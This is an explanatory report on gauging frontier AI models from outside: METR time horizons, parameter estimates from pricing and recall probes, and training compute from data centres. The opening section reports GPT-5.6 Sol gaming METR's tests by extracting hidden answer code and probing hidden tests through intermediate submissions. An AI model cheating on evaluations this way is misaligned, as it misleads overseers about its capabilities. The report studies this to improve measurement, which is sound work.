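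Developers can also raise a score without any leak by training a model on tasks that resemble the test. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* argues that developers are trying to improve on the kinds of task that METR uses. The model gains a real skill from this training, but an analyst would be wrong to assume that it has improved equally at work it wasn't trained for.

Cheating is harder to handle because it can happen on any task, including a new one. METR defines it as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests.

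#### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs with detected cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What a reader of this figure alone would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
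| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | It is about ten months ahead of Opus 4.6 |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | It is at least a year and a half ahead of Opus 4.6 |

The leads in the last column assume a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 and a doubling every four months. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* also notes that 11.3 hours would put the model behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. An outsider who saw only the lowest figure would think OpenAI had roughly matched a model from February, while one who saw only the highest might think it had made a historic leap.

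METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

The figures are so far apart partly because the curve relating success rate to task length, which is used to calculate a time horizon, is shallow. With the slope of 0.58 calculated earlier for Claude Opus 4.5, raising a model's success rate on tasks of a given length from 40% to 80% multiplies its 50% horizon by about 22. METR's lowest and highest figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of at least 24. If that model's slope is similar, cheating in about two out of five runs on long tasks could account for nearly all of the difference.

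Each way of scoring a run in which the model cheated has its own bias. The model might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure tends to make the estimate too low. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for, say, machine-learning skill when it has only shown skill at finding flaws in a test. Leaving the run out is fair only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't have solved. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, leaving out those runs hides failures and raises the estimate.

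Of the three figures, 11.3 hours is the safest to use as a cautious estimate of honest work, though it would still be too high if METR failed to detect some cheating. It is also specific to METR's set-up. METR believes that the prompts in the agent software and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might get a different horizon from the same model.

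METR's overall judgement relied on other evidence, namely further benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. On that basis, METR believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks, and concluded that it would not enable fully automated AI research. That is probably the best reading of the evidence, but the trend can't reveal a sudden jump, and the extra scores came from the developer. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, though it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information.

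### Tasks that a program can score

Most benchmarks use tasks that a program can score, because hiring experts to judge every attempt would be slow and expensive. Such tasks can make a model look more useful than it is, even if it never cheats. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real work. Automatic scoring limits how open-ended a task can be and how much it depends on value judgements. The tasks also involve no other agents to work with or compete against, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few have severe consequences for a mistake.

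Witkin concludes that the time horizon graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical scoring selects for clear-cut tasks and leaves out the messiness of real work. He contrasts time horizons of hours with company data in which models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October.

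Witkin's conclusion goes too far, since much paid work is well specified and easy to check, and a model that can write a C compiler can do some of it. But he is right that an analyst can't simply assume a horizon applies to other work. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest when a program can recognize success. Models therefore improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to score. The three measures on which Epoch AI found a speed-up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, and it warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

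#### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update that includes less checkable work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public models on skills that matter to AI research and development. METR again rated the tasks by how long they took people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the new suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as tasks that are more open-ended. Longer tasks should help with the problem that Opus 4.6 exposed, because METR can't find the limits of the strongest models without tasks they fail.

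The update found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Newsroom America reports a doubling time of four months, but that figure is for the earlier plot and isn't a new measurement. It is close to METR's January estimate of 131 days for models released since 2023.

Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the results. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful. Models also fell short of human performance at scoring philosophical arguments. Both skills matter for automating AI research, which requires deciding which experiments are worth running and whether an argument is sound.

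The lower-bound argument applies to these failures too. Better prompts, or examples of evaluations that METR had found useful, might have produced a few good designs. The result is also hard to judge without knowing how many human-designed evaluations the same staff would have called useful. But the weakness appeared in two quite different tasks, and it would be expected if training works best on answers that a program can check. It is reasonable to treat the weakness as a real gap in current models, though not as evidence of how long the gap will last.

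Kinniment and colleagues state in their paper's full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". This is partly because tasks lasting days or weeks are expensive to try out on people, and open-ended tasks need human judges who may disagree. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests but said that a fuller understanding would need much more work.

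The human times are uncertain. In a forum post from 29 November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how errors in these times affect METR's results. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks turned out to be longer than METR had assumed. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

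Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that doubles every horizon leaves the rate of growth unchanged, so an outsider can trust METR's trend more than its figure for any one model. But ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the trend. Those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the horizons of the strongest models would be too low by the largest factor, so progress would have been faster than the graph shows.

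## Estimating a model's size from its public interface

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't say how many parameters their leading models have, but any paying customer can collect clues. Size is a weak guide to capability, because a well-trained small model can match an older one ten times as large on standard tests. But knowing a model's size helps an analyst work out what it costs to run, and whether its developer got ahead by building a bigger model or training it better.

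A model's size can mean its total number of parameters or the number active at a time. The two are the same in a *dense* model, which uses all its parameters for every piece of text. Many recent models instead use a *mixture-of-experts* design, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active at a time. The total limits how much the model can store, while the active number largely determines how much computation each word takes.

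### Price and speed

A larger model does more computation for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces, so it tends to run more slowly and cost more. An analyst who makes some assumptions about the chips can therefore estimate a model's size from its speed and price. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI used this method to estimate that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, based on its speed of 100 to 150 tokens a second and its price of $10 per million tokens, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 400 billion. The original GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion. Thompson, who publishes his own table of model sizes, quotes Epoch AI's warning that a similar estimate for OpenAI's o1 could "easily be off by a factor of 2", so an estimate of 200 billion could mean anything from 100 to 400 billion.

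Much of this error comes from things an outsider can't see, such as which chips the company uses and how many customers' requests it processes together. Prices also include an unknown profit margin. Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti found in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing* that input prices tend to rise with parameter count among models of known size. But companies also watch each other's prices. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same as Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2, and that both prices were 20% below those of the previous models. Competition explains this better than the two flagship models happening to be the same size.

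### Recall of obscure facts

An analyst can avoid the problem of chips and margins by looking at which facts a model can recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) starts from the fact that some knowledge can't be derived. A model that has learned arithmetic can add numbers it has never seen, but it can't work out the founding year of a small museum by reasoning. Reasoning might narrow the answer to the years between 1500 and 2025, but picking one of those roughly 500 years still takes about 9 bits of information, which the model has to store in its parameters. Experiments have put a model's capacity at between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. At 2 bits, a model with a billion parameters could hold at most about 220 million such dates, even if it stored nothing else.

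Nobody can count all the facts in a model, so Li tests a sample. The web mentions a few things constantly and most things rarely, and larger models retain more of the rarely mentioned ones. His test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, from common knowledge to extreme obscurity. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. Because it can only generate questions about facts it has retained, Li took the hard ones from the public database Wikidata and from records of computer scientists. A hard question might require the founding date of a minor sports club, or a researcher's field and one real paper, system, employer or co-author.

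Six "landmark" models of increasing size determine the tiers. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if a model with 32 billion parameters answers it correctly and one with 7.6 billion doesn't. The seventh tier holds the questions that none of the six answered correctly. Li dropped questions that a smaller landmark answered correctly and a larger one didn't, because these often had disputed answers. He later removed another 89, mostly because several people or places shared a name.

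A model's score is its share of correct answers, with each tier counting equally. To turn scores into sizes, Li tested 93 open models, whose parameter counts are public and range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion. The scores lie close to a straight line (R² = 0.91), and his published estimates correspond to this formula:

score in % = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Every tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to a model's score. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 72.2%. Subtracting 24.2 and dividing by 15.9 gives 3.02, and raising 10 to that power gives an estimated size of about 1,050 billion parameters.

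To measure the error, Li left out one open model at a time, refitted the line to the other 92, and estimated the omitted model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48. The estimate was within a factor of 2 for 72% of the models and within a factor of 3 for 86%. The band that should contain 90% of true sizes extends by a factor of 3.2 in either direction, so for an estimate of 1,000 billion parameters it runs from about 310 billion to 3,200 billion.

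These estimates are too coarse for most comparisons between rival models. Li puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters and Claude Fable 5 at 3.5 trillion. If the two errors are independent, the ratio between the sizes is uncertain by a factor of about 5 either way, so Fable 5 could easily be the larger model. Both estimates also extend the line beyond the range where Li could check it, since he had only two calibration points above a trillion parameters. Tunguz (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July. Running the questions on it would be a good way to test whether the line continues.

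Ordinary benchmarks are worse guides to size than Li's questions because models of a given size keep getting better at them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, open models of the same size gained about two percentage points a month, so a calibration of scores to size soon goes out of date. On Li's questions the gain was 0.13 points a month, which could be chance.

#### Refusals and lower bounds

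A refusal scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. A difference of 4.8 points corresponds to a factor of 2 in size, so if a model refuses one question in 20 and could have answered those correctly, it will look about half as large as it is.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower than the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which, if taken literally, would make it less than a twentieth of the size. But Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while 3.7 Sonnet refused only 15% and often made up answers instead. Li's estimates for Claude Opus also fall, from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, as the models refused more often. He treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds, because these models may store more facts than their answers show. This is plausible, though the older models' answers don't prove that the newer ones still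 hold the same facts.

The "lower bound" can also be too high, because it allows for refusals but not for errors in the other direction. Li's line puts Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters, seven times its real size. The estimate also depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. Reasoning raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 17.3 points, which multiplies its apparent size by 12. The average gain was only 2.3 points, but an analyst can't tell in advance how much a closed model would gain.

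#### The first version and its critics

In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, Li estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, and the claim circulated on Twitter. That version took points off for wrong answers. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found that Li's code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. Small models guess wildly at hard questions, so this raised their scores and flattened the line relating score to model size. As a result, each extra point at the top implied many more parameters.

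Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers. With both problems fixed, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, and the 90% band widened from a factor of 3.0 to 5.7. They didn't have much faith in the new estimate either, and took the drop as evidence that the method depends too heavily on its setup.

Li largely agreed. He replied that his AI agent and Claude Code had generated the paper, code and dataset in about four days, and that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. When he recalculated GPT-5.5's size under different settings, his estimates ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. The 4.7 trillion estimate comes from the revised version, which drops the penalty for wrong answers.

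The factor of 3.2 therefore understates the uncertainty, because it covers how far open models scatter around one line but not the choice of scoring rule. In Li's recalculations, removing the floor alone cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 8.8 to 1.9 trillion parameters. A good fit to the open models doesn't show which rule is right. With a small penalty for wrong answers, Sturb and LawrenceC got a better fit than Li's (R² = 0.925), but the resulting sizes for closed models seemed too low to them. Dropping the penalty is a reasonable way to reduce the number of settings to choose, but it doesn't guarantee a correct estimate. Stanford AIMS's *IKP* page now has the question-by-question answers of 170 test subjects, so other researchers can try their own scoring rules.

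One of Li's findings held up in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC tried: models of a given size haven't become noticeably better at recalling rare facts, however they are scored. This supports the basic idea of estimating size from recall of rare facts, even if the estimates for particular closed models are unreliable.

### Popular texts and response times

Testing models on obscure facts has a drawback, because one developer may have trained on a document that another never collected. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) instead uses texts that almost every developer's training data should contain. It estimates size from how often a model can supply the next word of passages from 37 famous works, such as *Hamlet* and the United States Constitution.

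On 19 dense open models, size explained most of the differences (R² = 0.95). When Nikolić held out each model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of 2 of the true size. For mixture-of-experts models, the method gives only a lower bound. The bound was correct for all 16 models tested, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. Sixteen successes are also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 17%.

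Most leading closed models may well be mixtures of experts, so an analyst will usually get only the lower bound. This helps explain two seemingly conflicting estimates for one of OpenAI's small "mini" models: Nikolić found a lower bound of 12 billion parameters, whereas Li's first version gave 137 billion. If the bound can be as low as 11% of the true size, the model could have up to about 110 billion parameters, which is well inside the band around Li's figure.

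*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's parameter count from the log-probabilities of the tokens it returns and the delay before its first token. For models above 3 billion parameters, the estimates were off by 53% on average when the hidden dimension (how many numbers the model uses internally to represent each token) was already known, and by about 65% when it had to be estimated too. All the models tested were open, had at most 30 billion parameters and ran on a server calibrated for the purpose, so these results are not a reason to expect the same accuracy for a commercial model of unknown design.

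Epoch AI measured how the delay grows with prompt length for four closed models. The delay curved clearly upwards for GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol, but Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 behaved very differently. Ellis and colleagues saw a similar difference among open models, where the Qwen 3.5 family needed a separate line. An analyst who calibrates on one design could therefore mistake a difference in design for a difference in size.

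### Shared and independent errors

Two estimates that agree are more convincing if they could have gone wrong for different reasons. The table shows which problems affect which signal.

| Source of error | Price and speed | Obscure facts | Popular texts | Response timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown chips and server load | Large | Little or none | Little or none | Large |
| Differences in training data | None | Large | Smaller | None |
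| Refusals and later retraining | None | Large | Some | None |
| Mixture-of-experts design | Signal follows active parameters more than the total | Signal follows the total, with more scatter | Lower bound only | Uncertain outside a calibrated server |
| Profit margin | Large for price | None | None | None |

Estimates based on recall of facts and of famous texts both depend on the model's memory. If a developer's training makes the model forget material or avoid reciting it, both estimates will be too low, and their agreement will be weak evidence of the model's size. Estimates based on price, speed and timing all depend on hardware. A new chip can make a large model respond as fast as a smaller one, but it doesn't change which facts the model can recall. Combining an estimate from memory with one from speed is therefore better than combining two of the same kind, provided the analyst remembers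 that speed mostly reflects active parameters. A model that recalls a great deal and still runs fast is probably a large mixture of experts.

All these methods rely on open models for calibration or comparison, so if closed developers train differently as a group, every estimate can be off in the same direction. One reader of the post by Sturb and LawrenceC expected the recall method to underestimate size more and more, because developers gain little commercially from teaching a model extremely obscure facts.

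### Identifying a model

Sometimes an analyst wants to know which model is behind an interface, for example because a reseller may be passing off one model as another. A size estimate isn't enough to identify the model, since thousands of models could have 30 billion parameters. But if the analyst can reliably identify the model, they can use everything already known about it, including its size if the developer has published it.

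The token counts that an interface reports are easy to collect and can help identify a model's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Tokenizers split text differently, so two models whose counts always match, apart from a constant difference, probably use the same one. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) tested in August whether such a match also shows that the models belong to the same family. Chen sent 30 texts to 24 pairs of models, using 12 pairs to set a threshold and keeping the other 12 for a final test.

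The threshold separated the first 12 pairs perfectly. In the final test, only six pairs returned enough usable data. The method correctly rejected both pairs from different families but recognized only two of the four from the same family. One failure involved dated versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, even though the undated versions had passed in the first round.

Taken at face value, these results mean that a mismatch only halves the odds that two models are related, which would lower a 50% probability to 33%. But the results include only four related pairs, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from 15% to 85%. A match is good evidence of a shared tokenizer, but the models may still be unrelated, because developers can reuse a tokenizer in a model they train from scratch.

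Shared mistakes may be better evidence that two models are related. Li looked at rare-fact questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often their answers matched. Answers from different companies' models almost never matched. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time, which suggests that they share the same underlying weights. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 matched on eight of nine such questions, which is consistent with Anthropic's description of 4.1 as an update.

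Successive versions with similar names often shared few wrong answers. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 shared none of 15, and the overlap at each step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 was below 10%. Li reads this as a sign of separate training runs, although the counts are small and a heavily modified older model could produce the same result. An analyst therefore can't assume that a size estimate for GPT-5 also applies to GPT-5.4.

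## Estimating training compute from chips, power and money

Outsiders can't measure an unreleased model's price or response time, or test its knowledge of obscure facts. But its developer had to train it on chips, which need buildings, electricity and cooling. From these physical signs, an analyst can estimate how much power a site uses, how many chips it holds, how much training compute they could supply and, finally, how capable the resulting model should be. The analyst can check the first steps against permits and company figures, but not the last, which is the weakest.

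### From a building to a number of chips

Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centres and explains how it finds and measures them. It starts from news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans, a row of diesel generators for backup power, and an electrical substation. Permits add details missing from the images, such as the number and capacity of the generators, but the plans they describe may have changed since.

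Cooling equipment indicates how much power a site can use now, because the electricity that chips consume turns into heat. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat a unit can remove based on its type, its floor space and the number and width of its fans. One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, which gives an estimated cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow through the towers, as listed in a permit, converts to about 212 MW.

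After a small correction for heat from other equipment, the cooling capacity gives the *IT power*, which is what the computers themselves use. The number of chips follows from a second formula:

chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws 700 watts. Including the rest of its server multiplies that by 1.82, and including other computing equipment in the building multiplies it by a further 1.14, for a total of about 1.45 kW per chip. If we round this to 1.5 kW, a site with 150 MW of IT power holds about 100,000 chips.

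News reports often give a site's total power, which includes cooling and lighting. Epoch AI assumes that total power is 1.2 times the IT power at large cloud companies and 1.4 times elsewhere. If the 150 MW is total power, the site could power only about 74,000 to 86,000 H100s.

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where it had another figure for comparison, its cooling model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. The model may be less accurate than this range suggests, because Epoch AI had adjusted it using the same comparisons. Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, so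 the method doesn't work on them.

The analyst also needs to know which chips the site contains. Epoch AI usually infers this from the chips the owner had bought by then. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 237 MW of IT power and computing capacity equal to 199,000 H100s. It projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028. Power would rise by a factor of 1.7 and computing capacity by a factor of 4.5, because newer chips do more computation per watt. An analyst who estimated the power correctly but assumed the older mix of chips would underestimate the site's 2028 capacity by a factor of 2.7.

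### From chips to training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out the next step:

training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

*Utilisation* is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is typically 30% to 50% in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The table gives figures for the 150 MW site over a 90-day run.

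| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power to chips | 150 MW / 1.5 kW | 100,000 chips |
| Chips to peak speed | 100,000 × 10^15 operations a second | 10^20 a second |
| Peak speed to actual speed | 10^20 × 40% | 4 × 10^19 a second |
| Actual speed to training compute | 4 × 10^19 × 7.8 million seconds | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

Suppose the number of chips, the utilisation and the number of days are each uncertain by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.41, and three independent errors of that size combine to 0.41 × √3, or 0.70, which corresponds to a factor of 2. The estimate then ranges from about 1.5 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. If all three errors are in the same direction, the estimate is off by a factor of 3.4.

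A factor of 1.5 is generous for utilisation, though there is little evidence behind the usual range. Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models in its analysis of what drives compute growth. The same factor may be too small for the number of days, because outsiders usually have to guess how long a run lasted.

The peak speed is uncertain too. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and nearly twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. If so, the same run could reach about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Adding a factor of 2 for the number format, as a fourth independent error, widens the overall uncertainty to a factor of 2.7.

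These estimates assume that the whole site trained one model, and an outsider seldom knows whether it did. Cloud companies rent computing power to AI developers under deals that are often secret, and Epoch AI marks even Google DeepMind's use of Google's own Omaha site as "speculative". Developers also use chips for experiments and for serving customers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports indicating that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to final training runs or serving customers. Developers can also split a single run across several sites. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5, so OpenAI trained it on several.

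Epoch AI therefore grades its published estimates by how much someone had to assume. The 90% interval is a factor of 3 either way for a "confident" estimate, 10 for a "likely" one and 31 for a "speculative" one. The estimate of GPT-4's training compute is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. A speculative estimate of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP would have an interval from 10^25 to 10^28 FLOP. The factor of 2 applies only if the analyst already knows that the model was trained only at this site.

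A second formula provides a partial check. For ordinary language models, training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens of training text, counting only the active parameters in a mixture-of-experts model. A run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP could train a model with a trillion active parameters on about 50 trillion tokens. If the model's speed suggested only 100 billion active parameters, using that much compute would take more than 500 trillion tokens. That would be a reason to suspect that the run used only part of the site, or that much of the compute went into something other than processing training text.

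#### What spending adds

When a data centre's power is unknown, an analyst can estimate it from the site's cost. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networks and the rest to land, buildings and electrical works. A company that announces a $5.7 billion site is therefore probably planning about 150 MW. But Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt to every site, so its figure of $9.0 billion for Omaha is 237 MW multiplied by $38 a watt. Because that cost was calculated from the power estimate, it can't be used to confirm the estimate.

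The example run takes 216 million chip-hours, which would cost $540 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. Published costs can cover much less than the whole effort. The well-known figure for DeepSeek-V3, for example, excludes earlier research and experiments. A company's total spending covers much more than one model, so it can be used to estimate the largest training run the company could have paid for, but not what any particular run used.

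### Sites that nobody has declared

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in small or obscure sites. But a state that wanted to break an agreement on AI would have a reason to hide a site, and methods such as counting a building's fans work only on sites that analysts have found.

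*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site has to be before its outward signs disappear. The first three columns of the table come from that analysis. The last column uses the speed and utilisation from the worked example.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | 29 days |
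| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | About 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | About 8 years |

Four proposed international agreements would set a strict limit on training compute, at 10^24 FLOP in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two. A site with 1,000 chips would exceed the lowest limit in a month. To enforce that limit, inspectors would have to find sites this small, which look like supermarkets from above.

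The 10 MW boundary depends on a single open analysis, in which a program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one above 10 MW and missed all four below. The largest it missed was 3.2 MW, so the test doesn't show where between 3.2 and 10 MW detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. They also warn that a determined state might conceal 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

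Electricity use is another sign, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, though so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and telephone exchanges. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a state could also avoid the public grid. The reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to a few hundred megawatts, and 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW. The same work estimates that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year. If that continued for five years, a site would need only about 14 MW to match the 150 MW example.

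Heat is harder to suppress, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes infrared imaging as particularly promising for concealed sites. It also lists employees, contractors and local residents as possible whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds another source of evidence, the records of companies that supply data centres, which need many specialised parts besides chips. However, it says searches would struggle with underwater sites and others that combine concealment with strong security.

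Investigators can also start from the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips if they cooperated, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. This share could be higher because governments can demand customer records that the public never sees. The missing 1.5% of 20.2 million would still be about 300,000 chips, three times as many as in the worked example, though they would be much less useful scattered over hundreds of small sites than gathered in one.

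Koopmanschap and Barten give sizes rather than durations, so we still don't know how long a site could stay hidden. Suppose searchers have a 20% chance each year of finding a site with 10,000 chips. That site would need 900 days for the run in the example and would have a 58% chance of finishing it unnoticed. A site with 100,000 chips would need only 90 days, but it could be found during construction. The largest data centres take up to two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and for much of that time satellite images can show cleared ground and unfinished roofs.

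### From compute to capability

An analyst can estimate a model's capability from its training compute by fitting a curve to models whose compute and benchmark scores are both known, then reading off the score for the estimated compute. Epoch AI also often uses such curves to estimate a model's compute from its scores. It warns against using those estimates to study how compute affects scores, because they already assume a relationship between the two. The curve holds only for models trained with similar methods. When Epoch AI estimated the compute of leading models from 2024, it compared them only with models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

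GPT-5 illustrates how a change in methods can throw off estimates based on past trends. Earlier GPT generations each used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that continuing this trend would have required about 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5's pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. The exact amounts are uncertain. GPT-5 was still better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

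The main reason was a change in *post-training*, the phase after pretraining. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Developers then learned to train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that this let them cut pretraining compute by about a factor of 10 and still get the same performance. In its example, a model that cost $20 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train could match one that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Epoch AI says the factor is rough, is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

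OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the computing power for experiments and perhaps the training data, while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. A smaller model was quicker to experiment on.

Some of the improvement also comes from computation done when the model is used. A reasoning model uses chips and power to write out its working, and no estimate of training compute includes them. Two developers with equal training runs can therefore offer quite different capabilities if one has the resources to let its model work longer on each problem.

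Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more capability from the same compute, also comes in smaller steps than this one. An analyst who compares a new model with one from 18 months earlier has to allow for all the progress made in between. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the new model would need about a fifth of the compute for the same capability. At ten times a year, it would need about a thirtieth. These two rates are invented to show how sensitive the estimate is to the assumed rate of progress. Choosing one over the other changes the estimate by a factor of 6, three times the uncertainty in the worked example.

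Training compute used to grow 100-fold with each GPT generation. On a logarithmic scale, an error of a factor of 2 in compute is therefore only 15% of a generation, while missing the factor of 10 from reasoning methods is an error of half a generation. An analyst who didn't know that the methods had changed would gain little from counting chips more carefully.

Compute still matters. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run, and Epoch thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. Among models that use similar methods, those trained with more compute tend to be better. But the largest training runs don't reliably produce the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, even though the compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold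 each year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute and didn't clearly beat its rivals.

The same goes for parameter count. Lockwood lists GPT-4.5's price as 15 times GPT-4o's for input and 10 times for output, and thinks this probably reflects GPT-4.5's size. Yet Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. This is his view of OpenAI's thinking, so it is weaker evidence than a test result. If he is right, an outsider who knew both models' sizes and used them to rank the models' coding ability would have got the order wrong.

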